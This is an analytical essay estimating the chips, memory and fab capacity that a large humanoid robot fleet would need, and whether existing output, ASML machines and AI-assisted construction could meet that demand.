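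Sharing a chip between robots worked well for some models. One A100 could process four π0.5 requests together in 158 milliseconds, almost as fast as a separate Thor for each robot. The A100's die is about twice the size of Thor's, so sharing roughly halved the silicon area per robot, although the A100 uses an older manufacturing process. Image-recognition models gained almost nothing from being run together. When a mapping model shared the A100 with π0.5, the delay for π0.5 rose by 75% or 230%, depending on how the software divided the processor.

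### One robot, ten or a hundred per processor

The calculated demand for chips depends most on how many robots share each data-centre processor. Deloitte estimates that the leading AI chip company gets about 20 processors from each wafer, compared with 115 Thors. The table uses the figure of 20 per wafer for ten million new robots a year, and assumes that each robot also keeps an onboard processor of 100 square millimetres, about the size of a phone's. The memory column uses Chiam and colleagues' break-even point of five robots and leaves out the robots' small onboard memory.

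| Where the model runs | Data-centre processors a year | Leading-edge wafers a month | Memory wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a Thor in each robot | None | 7,300 | 45,000 |
| Data centre, one robot per processor | 10 million | 43,000 | 227,000 |
| Data centre, ten robots per processor | 1 million | 5,800 | 23,000 |
| Data centre, 100 robots per processor | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2,300 |

The table's break-even point for processor wafers is also about seven robots, which supports Chiam and colleagues' estimate. The small onboard processors alone take about 1,600 wafers a month, which limits the savings from sharing each larger processor among 100 robots instead of ten.

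Deloitte expects the world to make about 20 million AI processors in 2026. A fleet of ten million robots would need half of them if each robot used one processor. Nvidia first ran DreamZero on two processors per robot, and at that rate the fleet would need all of them. If seven robots shared each processor, the fleet would need 1.4 million, or 7%.

So the same model running the same number of robots could need all of the world's AI processors or a fourteenth of them, depending on how well engineers have optimised it. Better software could reduce demand further, but companies might use the savings to run larger models, as they have with language models, in which case the number of robots per processor might not rise. Binder's estimate that an eight-processor server can replace about 130 workers implies around 16 workers per processor, between the middle and bottom rows of the table.

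Some robots would need very little of this computing. A machine that moves the same boxes all day can use a small model on a cheap onboard processor. The fleet's demand for chips depends heavily on how many of its robots have to handle unfamiliar jobs.

### When each kind of chip becomes scarce

A reasonable warning level for a chip shortage is when robots use 10% of world output, though there is no exact threshold. Patel thought TSMC could find at most 5–10% more for Google at short notice in 2026. The table shows how many robots a year would use 10% or all of each kind of chip, at the 2025 or 2026 output rates given above.

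| Chip | Assumption | Robots a year using 10% | Robots a year using all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre processors | One robot each | 2 million | 20 million |
| Data-centre processors | Seven robots each | 14 million | 140 million |
| Data-centre processors | 100 robots each | 200 million | 2 billion |
| Memory | 300 GB per robot | 14 million | 140 million |
| Memory | 128 GB per robot | 33 million | 330 million |
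| Memory | 32 GB per robot | 130 million | 1.3 billion |
| Mature-node chips | 1,500 per robot | 70 million | 700 million |
| Onboard processors | Two AI5s per robot | 74 million | 740 million |
| Onboard processors | One AI5 per robot | 150 million | 1.5 billion |

If robots were built at the rate in *AI 2027*, a million a month, only data-centre processors would pass the warning level, and only if each served a single robot. Memory would come close if each robot needed 300 GB. At today's production levels, precision reducers would run out at about 500,000 humanoids a year, well before any of these chips.

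AI companies are already short of memory and data-centre processors, so robot makers would have to bid against them for these chips even for the first robots they build. The 10% line is more useful for mature-node chips, for which demand has recently been weak.

The size of the robot's AI model matters more than any other assumption. It determines how much memory each robot carries, whether an onboard processor is enough, and how many robots a data-centre processor can serve. Going from one robot per data-centre processor to 100 changes the threshold a hundredfold, while doubling the number of onboard processors only halves it. Nobody knows yet how large a model a generally useful robot needs. Today's leading robot models have 5–14 billion parameters, compared with trillions for the largest language models, and Chiam and colleagues say it is unclear whether making them larger will help as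 much as it did for language.

If robot production doubled every year, it would go from using 10% of a chip's present output to all of it in about three years and four months. A new leading-edge fab could barely reach full output in that time, so chipmakers would have to start building before robots became a large part of their business.

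## Whether existing chip output could be diverted to robots

Until new fabs open, robot makers can get more chips only from stock, from idle capacity, or from wafers that now go into other products. A company with a useful robot could outbid phone and laptop makers fairly easily, and perhaps some data centres. But outbidding other buyers doesn't help if their chips are the wrong kind for robots, and switching production to another kind can take a long time, as carmakers learned between 2020 and 2023.

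### Who uses the wafers now

Epoch AI estimated in March 2026 that the four largest designers of AI processors (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's 3–5 nm wafers in 2025. That was roughly 400,000 of the 3.2–3.5 million made, and most of the rest went into phones, computers and other products. The four companies also used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, by value, and more than 90% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's main method of advanced packaging.

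This fits Dean's expectation that packaging and memory would limit AI chips while wafers were still available. Patel, speaking in the same month, thought hardly any spare wafers were left. Patel's and Epoch AI's accounts don't conflict much, because Epoch AI looked back at 2025 and averaged across 5 nm and 3 nm, while Patel was talking about 2026, when Nvidia was taking most of TSMC's 3 nm output.

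TSMC's revenue is shifting quickly toward high-performance computing, a category that includes AI processors, PC processors, server processors and network chips. The category's share of revenue rose from 57% in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025) to 61% in the first quarter of 2026 (TSMC, 2026). By the third quarter it was 68%, 张 reported, with phones at 21% and cars at 4%. TSMC's total revenue had grown 41% in a year, and high-performance computing accounted for nearly all of the increase.

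Data on mature-node wafers are much poorer. Buyers include makers of cars, appliances and industrial machines, as well as phone makers, who need mature-node chips for power supply and displays. Cars are the most useful comparison because a modern car contains roughly 1,000 to 1,500 chips, about as many as a humanoid. The world builds more than 90 million vehicles a year, so ten million humanoids would need about as many chips as a ninth of the vehicles built each year.

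If car plants switch to making robots, the chips that would have gone into cars become available, which helps the *AI 2027* scenario a little. Robot makers could use many of the cameras, memory chips and network chips, and some of the controllers. They would have more trouble with motor drivers, since a chip that drives a car window's motor may be too weak for a robot's knee, or made for a different voltage.

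### The world's stock of AI processors

Robots that use a data centre could draw on processors already installed, so the size of that stock matters too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database measures the stock in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. It counts chips delivered by five designers, including some not yet running, and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. Most of its estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low.

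Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put it at around 20 million in May. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled during 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also by Josh You, calculates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023.

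If additions kept growing at that rate, the stock was about 26–33 million in mid-2026 and will be about 41–53 million at the end of the year. The range depends on whether You's 20 million describes the end of 2025 or the spring of 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) implies a higher figure of 44 million for July, since it reports that more than 60 very large sites had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed total. But some of those sites were still under construction, so the true total may well be lower. Dean's projection for *AI 2027* gives about 28 million for mid-2026, so the scenario has held up well on this point.

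Ten million robots would need 30–38% of the world's mid-2026 stock of AI computing if each had the equivalent of an H100 to itself. If ten robots shared each H100, the fleet would need 3–4%, an amount the world now adds in a couple of weeks. Meta's main AI laboratory was using about that much at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Computing is also the easiest to divert, because a robot company can rent a processor that was running a chatbot an hour earlier. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025. Most of them rent processors out. The five leading AI developers together used only about 6 million H100-equivalents, so most of the stock was used for other purposes. The price could still be high. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?*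 that demand for AI models' output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

China makes most of the world's humanoids, but its robot makers have a smaller pool of computing power to rent from. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, only about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to China, including chips that China makes itself, compared with 72% to the United States. A tenth of the world's mid-2026 stock would be about 3 million H100-equivalents. If every robot needed its own H100, China couldn't run ten million robots even if it stopped using AI for everything else.

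### What a wafer earns

A robot's onboard processor needs a new chip, so its maker has to outbid other buyers for wafers. How much each buyer can bid depends on what it earns per wafer. The table assumes that 80% of each product's chips work. The H100 price comes from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and $3,000 is roughly the bulk price of Nvidia's largest Thor module at launch. The other prices, and the sizes of the phone and laptop chips, are round guesses.

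| Product | Chip size | Working chips per wafer | Price each | Revenue per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 814 mm² | 48 | $34,000 | $1.6 million |
| Jetson Thor | 400 mm² | 115 | $3,000 | $345,000 |
| Laptop processor | 150 mm² | 333 | $300 | $100,000 |
| Phone processor | 100 mm² | 512 | $150 | $77,000 |
| Motor or sensor chip | 4 mm² | 13,900 | $0.40 | $5,500 |

A wafer of robot processors brings in more than four times as much revenue as a wafer of phone processors, but only about a fifth as much as a wafer of H100s. This comparison overstates the revenue from robot processors, because the Thor price includes 128 GB of memory. If memory costs $10 a gigabyte, the rest of the module brings in only about $200,000 a wafer. The H100's price also includes memory and packaging, but they make up a much smaller share of it.

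This revenue goes to the company that designed the chip, not to TSMC, and it limits what the designer could pay for more wafers. TSMC charges by the wafer, at a price that depends mainly on the node.

To earn as much per wafer from Thors as from H100s, Nvidia would have to charge about $14,200 for each Thor, $11,200 more than it does now. That is a large increase for a robot with $30,000 worth of parts, but a robot that could replace an American labourer, whose pay Davidson and Hadshar put at $40,000 a year, would earn it back in less than four months. Today's humanoids can't replace a labourer, so their makers would be outbid for the wafers. Makers of the robots in *AI 2027* would win the bidding unless the same advances had made data-centre processors even more valuable, which they probably would have.

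Diverting chip output from phones would be easier. Processors for ten million robots a year would take about 7,300 wafers a month, enough to make around 45 million phone processors a year. Companies sell about 1.2 billion phones a year, so most people would hardly notice the loss. Robot makers could also afford to pay more for the cheap chips they need. If a robot contains $600 worth of them, paying double adds 2% to the cost of its parts.

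### How quickly a fab could switch

A fab that already makes a robot's processor can make more of it without new machines. It changes the masks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern, and uses more of its wafers for that processor. Epoch AI assumes in its supply estimates that fabs make the logic chips about 16 weeks before an AI processor ships. A robot maker that got wafers at such a fab could therefore have extra processors in about four months, while a new fab takes two to three years to build.

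Chip output can be diverted quickly only if the production line uses the process the robot chip was designed for, because redesigning a chip for another process can take a year or more. Nvidia's Thor shares a node with its Blackwell processors, so Nvidia could shift wafers from Blackwell to Thor without a redesign. It would have to redesign Thor to use the 3 nm lines that now make phone chips. Tesla has given itself more choice by preparing its AI5 chip for both TSMC and Samsung.

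Moving production between mature-node fabs can be just as hard. A motor driver needs transistors that withstand tens of volts, and a fab set up for low-voltage controllers may have no process for making them. TSMC's first Kumamoto fab, for example, used only half its capacity in early 2025, which left room for about 22,000 wafers a month at its originally planned size. That is enough wafer area for the small chips in at least 3 million robots a year, but the fab's 22 and 28 nm processes suit joint controllers much better than power transistors.

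TSMC's customers have also reserved capacity far in advance. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) relayed reports in March that customers including Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm had booked the first four Arizona fabs, three of which had not opened. By October, TSMC still could not meet demand. A new robot company would have to persuade one of these customers to give up reserved capacity. Nvidia and Tesla are in a better position because they buy wafers for other products and can move some to robots.

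Even a successful switch would help for only a limited time. Ten million Thors a year would use about 2.6% of the 3–5 nm wafers made in 2025. (The share is smaller in SEMI's figures, which include everything at 7 nm and below.) If phones use about 21% of the wafers, as their share of TSMC's revenue suggests, diverting half of the phones' wafers would supply about 40 million robots a year. An industry that doubled every year would grow from ten million robots to 40 million in two years. A fab takes about that long to build when things go well, so diversion could meet demand until the fab opened, but only if construction started at the same time as the diversion.

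### Memory and packaging in late 2026

The shortage of advanced packaging matters less to robot makers than to AI companies. Thor and similar processors use ordinary memory on the same circuit board, so they don't need high-bandwidth memory or CoWoS. A packaging shortage can even help robot makers, because AI companies have no use for more processor wafers than they can package. In 2025 this probably left wafers for other buyers.

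The packaging shortage is unlikely to protect robot makers' supply of wafers for long, because packaging lines can expand much faster than fabs. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, according to industry estimates used by Epoch AI. It still fell short of demand in July 2026. AI processors are also getting bigger. TSMC now makes packages with five times the area that a lithography machine can pattern at once and is developing versions with nine and 14 times that area, 张 reported. As TSMC adds packaging capacity, AI companies will be able to use more of the wafers that robot makers might have wanted.

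Memory is a more direct problem, because robots, phones and AI processors all depend on the same few manufacturers. Epoch AI thinks high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chips in late 2025. That December, a Micron executive described the mismatch between supply and demand as the worst in 25 years in the industry. AI demand had already raised the price of memory for phones, cars and games consoles. DIGITIMES reported in August 2026 that Nanya, a Taiwanese memory maker, had record sales in July because prices for DDR4, an older type of memory, were surging. Wei said in October that expensive components were still hurting sales of consumer goods.

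Robot makers could absorb higher memory prices more easily than phone makers. If memory rose by $10 a gigabyte, a robot with 128 GB would cost $1,280 more to build, or about 4% of its $30,000 parts cost. A $500 phone with 12 GB would cost $120 more, or 24% of its price. Phone makers would cut back first, so robot makers would in effect be buying memory that would otherwise have gone into cheap phones.

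Ten million robots with 128 GB of memory each would use as much memory as 160 million phones with 8 GB each. That is about 13% of the phones sold in a year, while the robots' processors would displace less than 4%.

Memory makers could also shift some production from high-bandwidth memory to ordinary memory. Micron says high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte, so a small shift would supply memory for many robots. But AI companies pay more for high-bandwidth memory and sign contracts for it well in advance, so memory makers have been shifting production toward it.

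### How carmakers ran out of chips

The best evidence of how diversion works in practice comes from carmakers, which tried to get chip capacity back from other industries between 2020 and 2023. They cancelled chip orders when the pandemic closed their plants in spring 2020. Chipmakers used the capacity to make chips for laptops, phones and games consoles, which people stuck at home were buying in large numbers. Car sales recovered within months, but by then the fabs were full.

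Several disruptions made the shortage worse. In February 2021 a winter storm cut power to fabs in Texas. In March a fire damaged a Renesas fab in Japan that made car chips, and that summer Covid outbreaks interrupted packaging plants in Malaysia. Deloitte also blamed the "bullwhip effect", in which companies along a supply chain can't see one another's real needs, so a small change in sales becomes a large change in orders. A buyer who expects to get half of what it asks for may order twice as much, and the chipmaker can't tell which orders are genuine. TSMC's Wei now has the same trouble judging orders from AI companies.

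S&P Global Mobility, which forecasts car production, estimated that the chip shortage reduced production by about 9.5 million cars and light trucks in 2021, 3 million in 2022 and half a million in the first half of 2023. The 2021 loss was about a tenth of carmakers' output. World vehicle production rose back above its 2019 level in 2023.

Carmakers lacked microcontrollers (the small processors that run windows, brakes and engines), power-management chips and other analogue chips. Most of these were made at 40 nm or above, and many cost a few dollars or less. In a survey published in January 2022, the US Commerce Department found that the typical buyer's stock of such chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five.

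Most of the early relief came from existing factories. TSMC said it would make about 60% more microcontrollers in 2021 than in 2020, mainly by reassigning capacity from other chips. Tesla developed 19 new versions of its controllers to use whatever chips were for sale, and rewrote the software to match. It delivered 87% more cars in 2021 than in 2020, while much of the industry was closing production lines. General Motors sold some cars without heated seats. Phone and PC sales fell in 2022, which freed more wafers.

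New fabs came too late to help much with the shortage. TSMC's Kumamoto fab and Texas Instruments' Sherman fab, both announced when the shortage was near its worst, started production long after it had ended. Bosch and Infineon did open fabs for car and power chips in 2021, in Dresden and in Villach, Austria, but they had started both in 2018, before the shortage. Chipmakers also tried to add machines to existing fabs, but Deloitte reported at the time that they had to wait more than ten months for lithography machines and more than six for wirebonders, which connect a chip to its package. Used machines were also scarce, and the small circuit boards inside chip packages took a year or more to arrive.

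I cannot say exactly how much each of these causes contributed to the recovery, but judging by the dates, fabs begun after the shortage started can have contributed little.

### The Nexperia dispute

Carmakers ran short of chips again in late 2025, this time because of a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes more than 100 billion diodes, transistors and simple logic chips a year, around a tenth of all chips sold worldwide by number, and many sell for a few cents. It makes most of its wafers in Europe but packages about 70% of its chips in China, mainly in Dongguan.

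At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, fearing that its owner would move production and technology out of Europe. Within days China banned exports of Nexperia chips packaged in China. By the end of October Honda had stopped a plant in Mexico and reduced output in the United States and Canada, and other carmakers warned that their chip stocks would last only weeks. China began allowing exports for civilian use in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order.

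But the company stayed divided. Its European side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese side started looking for other suppliers. In September 2026, Yicai (第一财经) reported that the Chinese business was still rebuilding its supply chain and that packaging output in Dongguan had not fully recovered.

A new fab would not have prevented this shortage, because the wafers existed but were in the wrong country. Other companies make equivalent parts, but carmakers have to test and approve a replacement, which can take months even for a transistor that costs less than a postage stamp. A humanoid has hundreds of power transistors in its joints, so it is at least as vulnerable to such a shortage as a car. In *AI 2027*, where the United States and China are arming against each other, either side could cause one deliberately.

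### How far the comparison with cars holds

The car shortage suggests that diverting chip output takes much longer than the four months a wafer spends in production. Carmakers knew about the shortage by the end of 2020, and chipmakers were moving capacity to them by early 2021, but losses didn't peak until the third quarter of that year. Smaller shortages continued for nearly two years after that. A robot industry that suddenly wanted millions more motor drivers should probably expect one to two years of shortages, even if it needed only a small share of world wafer output.

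Robot makers have some advantages that carmakers lacked. Their designs change every year or so, and they can copy Tesla and write software for several kinds of controller from the start. They can also stockpile chips. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota asked its suppliers to hold several months' supply, and it avoided large production cuts until the late summer of 2021. Six months' stock of cheap chips for a factory making 100,000 robots a year would cost about $30 million, far less than stopping the factory would.

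Carmakers also caused part of their own shortage by cancelling orders. A robot company could avoid that mistake, but it would have to place large orders, and perhaps pay in advance, before it knew whether its robots would sell.

The comparison is too optimistic for two reasons. The shortage eased in 2022 partly because people bought fewer phones and PCs, and a similar drop seems unlikely for AI processors or memory while demand keeps growing faster than supply. Carmakers also only needed enough chips to return to their 2019 output, and most of the fabs for that already existed. A robot industry that doubles every year would need twice as many chips by the time it had solved its first shortage.

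## Whether money, AI and robots could shorten the wait

Even if robot makers can buy chips that would otherwise go into phones and cars for a while, a robot industry that doubles every year will soon need its own fabs. A chipmaker with plenty of money, quick permits and very capable AI could probably copy a fab it already runs and go from ground-breaking to volume production in 20 to 24 months. Recent fabs have taken about three years. Most of the time saved would come from faster construction and machine installation. The supply of lithography machines is harder to speed up, and it limits how many fabs companies can equip at once.

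### Building the fab and installing its machines

Builders can finish sooner by spending more, up to a point. Blaschitz's example fab took 30–40 million working hours. A crew of 7,000, the number at Kumamoto, would need two to three years working single shifts. Three such crews working in rotation would, in theory, need 9–11 months. But nobody can fit out a cleanroom before the roof is sealed, and Kumamoto already had more workers than it could use.

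The Samsung engineer lists the month that concrete takes to reach full strength among the limits AI can't remove. But contractors can already avoid much of that wait, if someone pays for it, by casting beams and floor panels elsewhere and joining them on site. Airports also repair runways with cements that can carry traffic within hours. So concrete seems a weak reason to expect long construction times.

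Better planning probably saves more time than extra labour. If engineers settle the layout early, crews can run pipes and cables to the spot where each machine will stand and make only the last connection when the machine arrives. Late design changes undo this work, and a large fab has about 100,000 connections to change. An AI that could redraw the plans overnight and check every pipe for clashes would help a lot, so the engineer's estimate of three to six months saved looks reasonable.

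Installation could improve even more, since it took TSMC about a year longer in Arizona than in Kumamoto, and the company blamed a shortage of skilled people. The engineer says a beginner can learn entry-level fab work in 8–10 weeks, while a full technician's qualification takes two years. An AI that guided each worker step by step might let beginners do much of the skilled work, although owners would be nervous about beginners practising on a machine worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

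### How fast ASML can make more machines

ASML delivered 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to 快科技's *马斯克豪掷400亿美元欲买100台光刻机！阿斯麦却不敢把订单算进去* (2026). In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines that year. It planned to increase that capacity by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% increase for 2028.

| Year | EUV machines | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
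| 2025 | 48 | Delivered |
| 2026 | About 65 | Expected |
| 2027 | About 85 | Planned |
| 2028 | About 110 | Under study |

Chief executive Christophe Fouquet told investors that ASML could make both increases in its existing buildings (StatementDog's call transcript, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). The company was preparing for 110 machines before customers had ordered that many.

By October, Fouquet was saying that even the planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that ASML was looking for ways to expand further, as Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September. It has given no unit target for 2029 or 2030, though some customers already want to order for those years.

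Patel had expected ASML to make a little over 100 machines a year by 2030. If it makes 110 in 2028, demand from AI companies will have brought that output forward by about two years, without help from superintelligence. But the Samsung engineer's test for a real breakthrough was more than 200 machines a year within two years, and going from 65 to 110 is only a third of the increase needed. At 30% growth a year, ASML would pass 200 in 2031.

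The machines are also getting faster. ASML plans to supply 30% more machines in 2027 than in 2026. Roger Dassen, its finance chief, said the 2027 machines would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 ones, because customers would get newer models. ASML also sells upgrades for machines that customers already own. These need no new cleanroom, so they are one of the few ways to add leading-edge capacity within months.

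Even a rich new customer can't get machines quickly. The engineer puts the time between order and delivery at 12–18 months, and by July 2026 ASML had sold nearly all its standard EUV machines for 2027. A company that ordered then would probably have to wait until 2028 unless it persuaded another buyer to give up its place.

### The optics supplier, and what money bought last time

Every EUV machine needs a set of mirrors from the German optics company Zeiss, ASML's only supplier of them. Zeiss polishes the mirrors to within a fraction of a nanometre, measuring and correcting each surface many times. Outsiders don't know the most sets Zeiss could make in a year.

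A recent mistake with another kind of machine suggests how slowly optics supply adjusts. In 2025 ASML had Zeiss prepare for far fewer immersion machines than customers turned out to want. Immersion machines print through a film of water and make the finer layers of 28 nm chips, among others. According to StatementDog's transcript, Dassen said that output was weak in the first half of 2026 as a result, and that ASML would make up much of the loss in the second half. Shipments for the year would still be about 130, the same as in 2025. ASML therefore lost roughly a year of growth in immersion machines because its forecast was too low, even though it had been making them for well over a decade.

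Money does even less to speed up the development of a new machine. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to put €1.38 billion into ASML's research, largely to speed up EUV, and bought 23% of the company. Chipmakers began using EUV in volume production only around 2019. Superintelligent engineers might take much less than seven years, but they would still have to build prototypes, find out why they failed and build them again.

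The newest EUV machines, called high-NA, print finer patterns and can replace several exposures with one. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using them in volume production for some layers of its 18A chips, with yields matching those from standard machines. Fewer exposures would mean fewer steps per wafer and less time in the fab. However, an analyst on ASML's July call noted that TSMC had called the machines too expensive, and Fouquet accepted that they still had to mature before they would save customers money.

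### How many wafers one machine supports

Patel's figures allow a rough estimate of how many wafers one machine can support. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 49,000 passes a month. Each 3 nm wafer needs about 20 passes, so one machine supports roughly 2,500 of these wafers a month. Judging by Patel's totals, a memory wafer needs about five passes, so one machine supports nearly 10,000 a month.

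Making the processors and memory for ten million robots a year would take about eight EUV machines, less than a tenth of what ASML plans to make in 2027. About three would make the processors, with one Thor in each robot, and about five would make the memory, at 128 GB per robot. A billion robots a year would need about 800 machines, or more than seven years of ASML's output at the 2028 rate.

If ASML makes 110 machines in 2028 and half go to logic fabs, those 55 will support about 135,000 wafers a month, about a tenth of the capacity SEMI forecast for 7 nm and below that year. ASML's sales of new machines in the second quarter of 2026 were split almost evenly between logic and memory. Faster machines would support more wafers, but a company that could build a fab in a year would still have to get its machines from those 110.

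AI might also help each machine process more wafers, for example by helping chemists develop a better photoresist, the light-sensitive film on the wafer. A resist that needed half as much light would let the machine expose each wafer faster. But photons arrive at random, and halving their number increases the relative variation by about 40%, which causes more defects. Chemists have struggled with this trade-off for years, and any new resist would need trials on real wafers.

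### Why wafers take months, and how many trials fit in a year

The time a wafer spends in the fab is roughly the number of patterned layers multiplied by the days per layer. A layer normally takes 1 to 1.5 days, including coating, etching and cleaning. A leading-edge chip has around 80 patterned layers, so its wafers need 80–120 days. Wafers for a 28 nm chip with 45 layers need 45–68 days.

Each full trial of new settings takes that long, plus the time to test the chips, find out what went wrong and decide what to change. The table allows 1.2 days per layer for ordinary wafers and 20 days for testing and analysis.

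| Kind of trial | Days in the fab | Days for testing and analysis | Trials a year, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm, ordinary | 54 | 20 | 4.9 |
| Leading-edge, ordinary | 96 | 20 | 3.1 |
| Leading-edge, instant analysis | 96 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Leading-edge, rush lot | 40 | 20 | 6.1 |
| Leading-edge, rush lot and instant analysis | 40 | 0 | 9.1 |

An AI that analysed the results instantly would therefore add less than one leading-edge trial a year if nothing else changed. Rush lots, which are small batches of wafers that go to the front of every queue, help much more. They can get through a layer in about half a day. Without the queues, AI analysis becomes more valuable, because the 20 days it saves are a third of each trial instead of a sixth.

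A busy fab can rush only a few per cent of its wafers, because every rush lot delays the others. To speed up all of them, it needs spare capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the machine is busy. Lowering u from 90% to 80% cuts the wait by more than half but cuts output by 11%. Finishing advanced wafers in Binder's 30 days would mean spending less than 0.4 days on each layer. A fab with a lot of spare capacity might come close to that, but an owner with enough orders to fill the fab would rather produce more wafers.

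Engineers also avoid full runs where they can. In a short-loop test, a wafer goes through only the steps they want to study, perhaps a few layers of wiring, and comes out in days or a couple of weeks. They can try dozens of changes this way for each full run. They can also use different settings for different wafers in one batch, and start a new batch every week without waiting for the last to finish. The limit in the table therefore applies to trials that depend on earlier results. Short tests can't replace every full run, because a change at step 50 might cause a fault that appears only at step 350.

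An AI could still learn far more from each run than people do, by choosing better experiments and comparing data from thousands of machines. The Samsung engineer doubts that it could replace real runs with simulation, since nobody can yet model thousands of interacting steps at this scale. That doubt is fair for the next few years, but even an imperfect simulation would save time if it ruled out most of the bad settings before anyone tried them.

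### Better yields and reliability tests

These trials matter much more for large chips than for small ones. In the simplest model of yield, the share of chips without a fatal defect is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of such defects per unit of area. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, only 14% of Thor-sized chips (4 cm²) would work. With 0.1, 67% would. For a 4 mm² motor chip, the yield would be 98% even with 0.5 defects per square centimetre.

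If each trial removes 30% of the remaining defects, going from 0.5 to 0.1 takes between four and five trials, or about a year and a half at the ordinary leading-edge pace. Rush lots would cut that to nine months. If AI raised the share removed in each trial to 50%, the ordinary pace would also take about nine months, and combining AI with rush lots would take four or five months. Both percentages are invented for illustration. AI would help a new leading-edge process more than a fab for motor chips, because the motor-chip fab can sell most of what it makes from the start. A company that copies a mature process also avoids most of this learning, as TSMC did in Arizona.

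Reliability tests are shorter but harder to speed up. Heat makes chips age faster, so a six-week test can stand in for years of use. 1,000 hours at 125 °C corresponds to about nine years at 55 °C, assuming a typical value for how strongly ageing depends on temperature (an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts). At 150 °C the same ageing would take only about 300 hours, less than two weeks. But a hotter test can cause faults that would never happen in a robot, and some packages can't withstand the heat.

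Chipmakers can save more time by starting production before the test results arrive and accepting that they may have to scrap the wafers. A robot company in a hurry would probably be glad to share that risk, at least for chips that don't affect safety.

### What AI has sped up so far

AI has most clearly helped chipmaking by speeding up calculations. In October 2025, Samsung announced that Nvidia's software had made part of its mask preparation 20 times faster. This step adjusts the pattern on each mask to compensate for blurring by the light that prints it, and it used to take days or weeks on ordinary processors. The speedup saves time whenever a design changes, but the wafers made with the new mask still take about three months.

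Tests of AI in process control show smaller gains. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik and colleagues, mostly at the toolmaker Lam Research, had engineers and algorithms compete to find settings for a simulated machine to etch a hole. Each simulated test added to the cost. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000, and algorithms working alone usually did worse. When the engineer began and an algorithm took over near the end, the cost fell to about $52,000. The experiment covered one manufacturing step out of a thousand and used algorithms far weaker than today's AI, so it could easily understate what is possible now.

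TSMC's Wei told investors in October 2024 that a 1% productivity gain from AI was worth about $1 billion to the company. Gains of a few per cent in working fabs are therefore very profitable, but they don't replace new fabs.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) described an AI system that removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming Google processor. The system also found a better way to assign work in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power. These gains are modest, but they came in circuits and software that experts had already worked on for years.

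Faster chip design would make existing fabs more useful to robot makers. If AI could adapt a chip to a different manufacturing process in a month instead of a year or more, a robot company could use whichever production line had room, though it would still need masks, wafers and tests. Faster design wouldn't open a new fab sooner, since designers can already work while the fab is being built.

Chipmakers also use AI and detailed computer models to plan whole fabs, but they rarely publish how many months this saves. No recent leading-edge fab has opened early enough to make AI planning the obvious explanation.

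### What robots could add

Carriers on ceiling tracks already move wafers between machines in an advanced fab, so robots could help mainly with maintenance and repairs. Even if they eliminated all the downtime in Patel's figures, EUV machines would process only 11% more wafers. In practice the gain would be much smaller, because fabs already have technicians on every shift and some downtime is for cleaning or calibration. The Samsung engineer's guess of less than 1% includes only the gains from fewer mistakes and better yields, so a total gain of a few per cent seems possible.

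Robots have more to do outside the cleanroom. A fab's machines are made in factories that depend on skilled manual work, and building the fab itself takes tens of millions of hours of labour. Three shifts of people can already keep one site busy day and night, so robots might not finish a single fab much faster, but they would make it easier to build 20 at the same time. Japan could hardly have done that when the Kumamoto fab alone took almost every crane.

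Robots could shorten the wait only once there were many of them. The first ones would have to work on fabs that people had designed and begun building, and at that stage human workers would still be fairly easy to hire.

### A rushed timetable

The next table gives a rough estimate for a leading-edge fab that copies an existing process. It assumes a site with power and water, a cooperative government, and machines that arrive on the day the cleanroom is ready.

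| Stage | Recent fabs | With money, AI and planning |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | About 8 months | 2 months |
| Ground-breaking to tool move-in | About 20 months | 12–14 months |
| Tool move-in to volume production | 12–24 months | 8–10 months |
| Total | 40–52 months | 22–26 months |

The last stage is the easiest to check. Crews need three or four months to install one complete set of machines, two rushed trials take another four months, and a reliability test adds six weeks, for a total of about nine months. Hua Hong's Wuxi fab produced its first wafers 17 months after ground-breaking, so the other estimates aren't far beyond what builders have done, though Wuxi makes much simpler chips.

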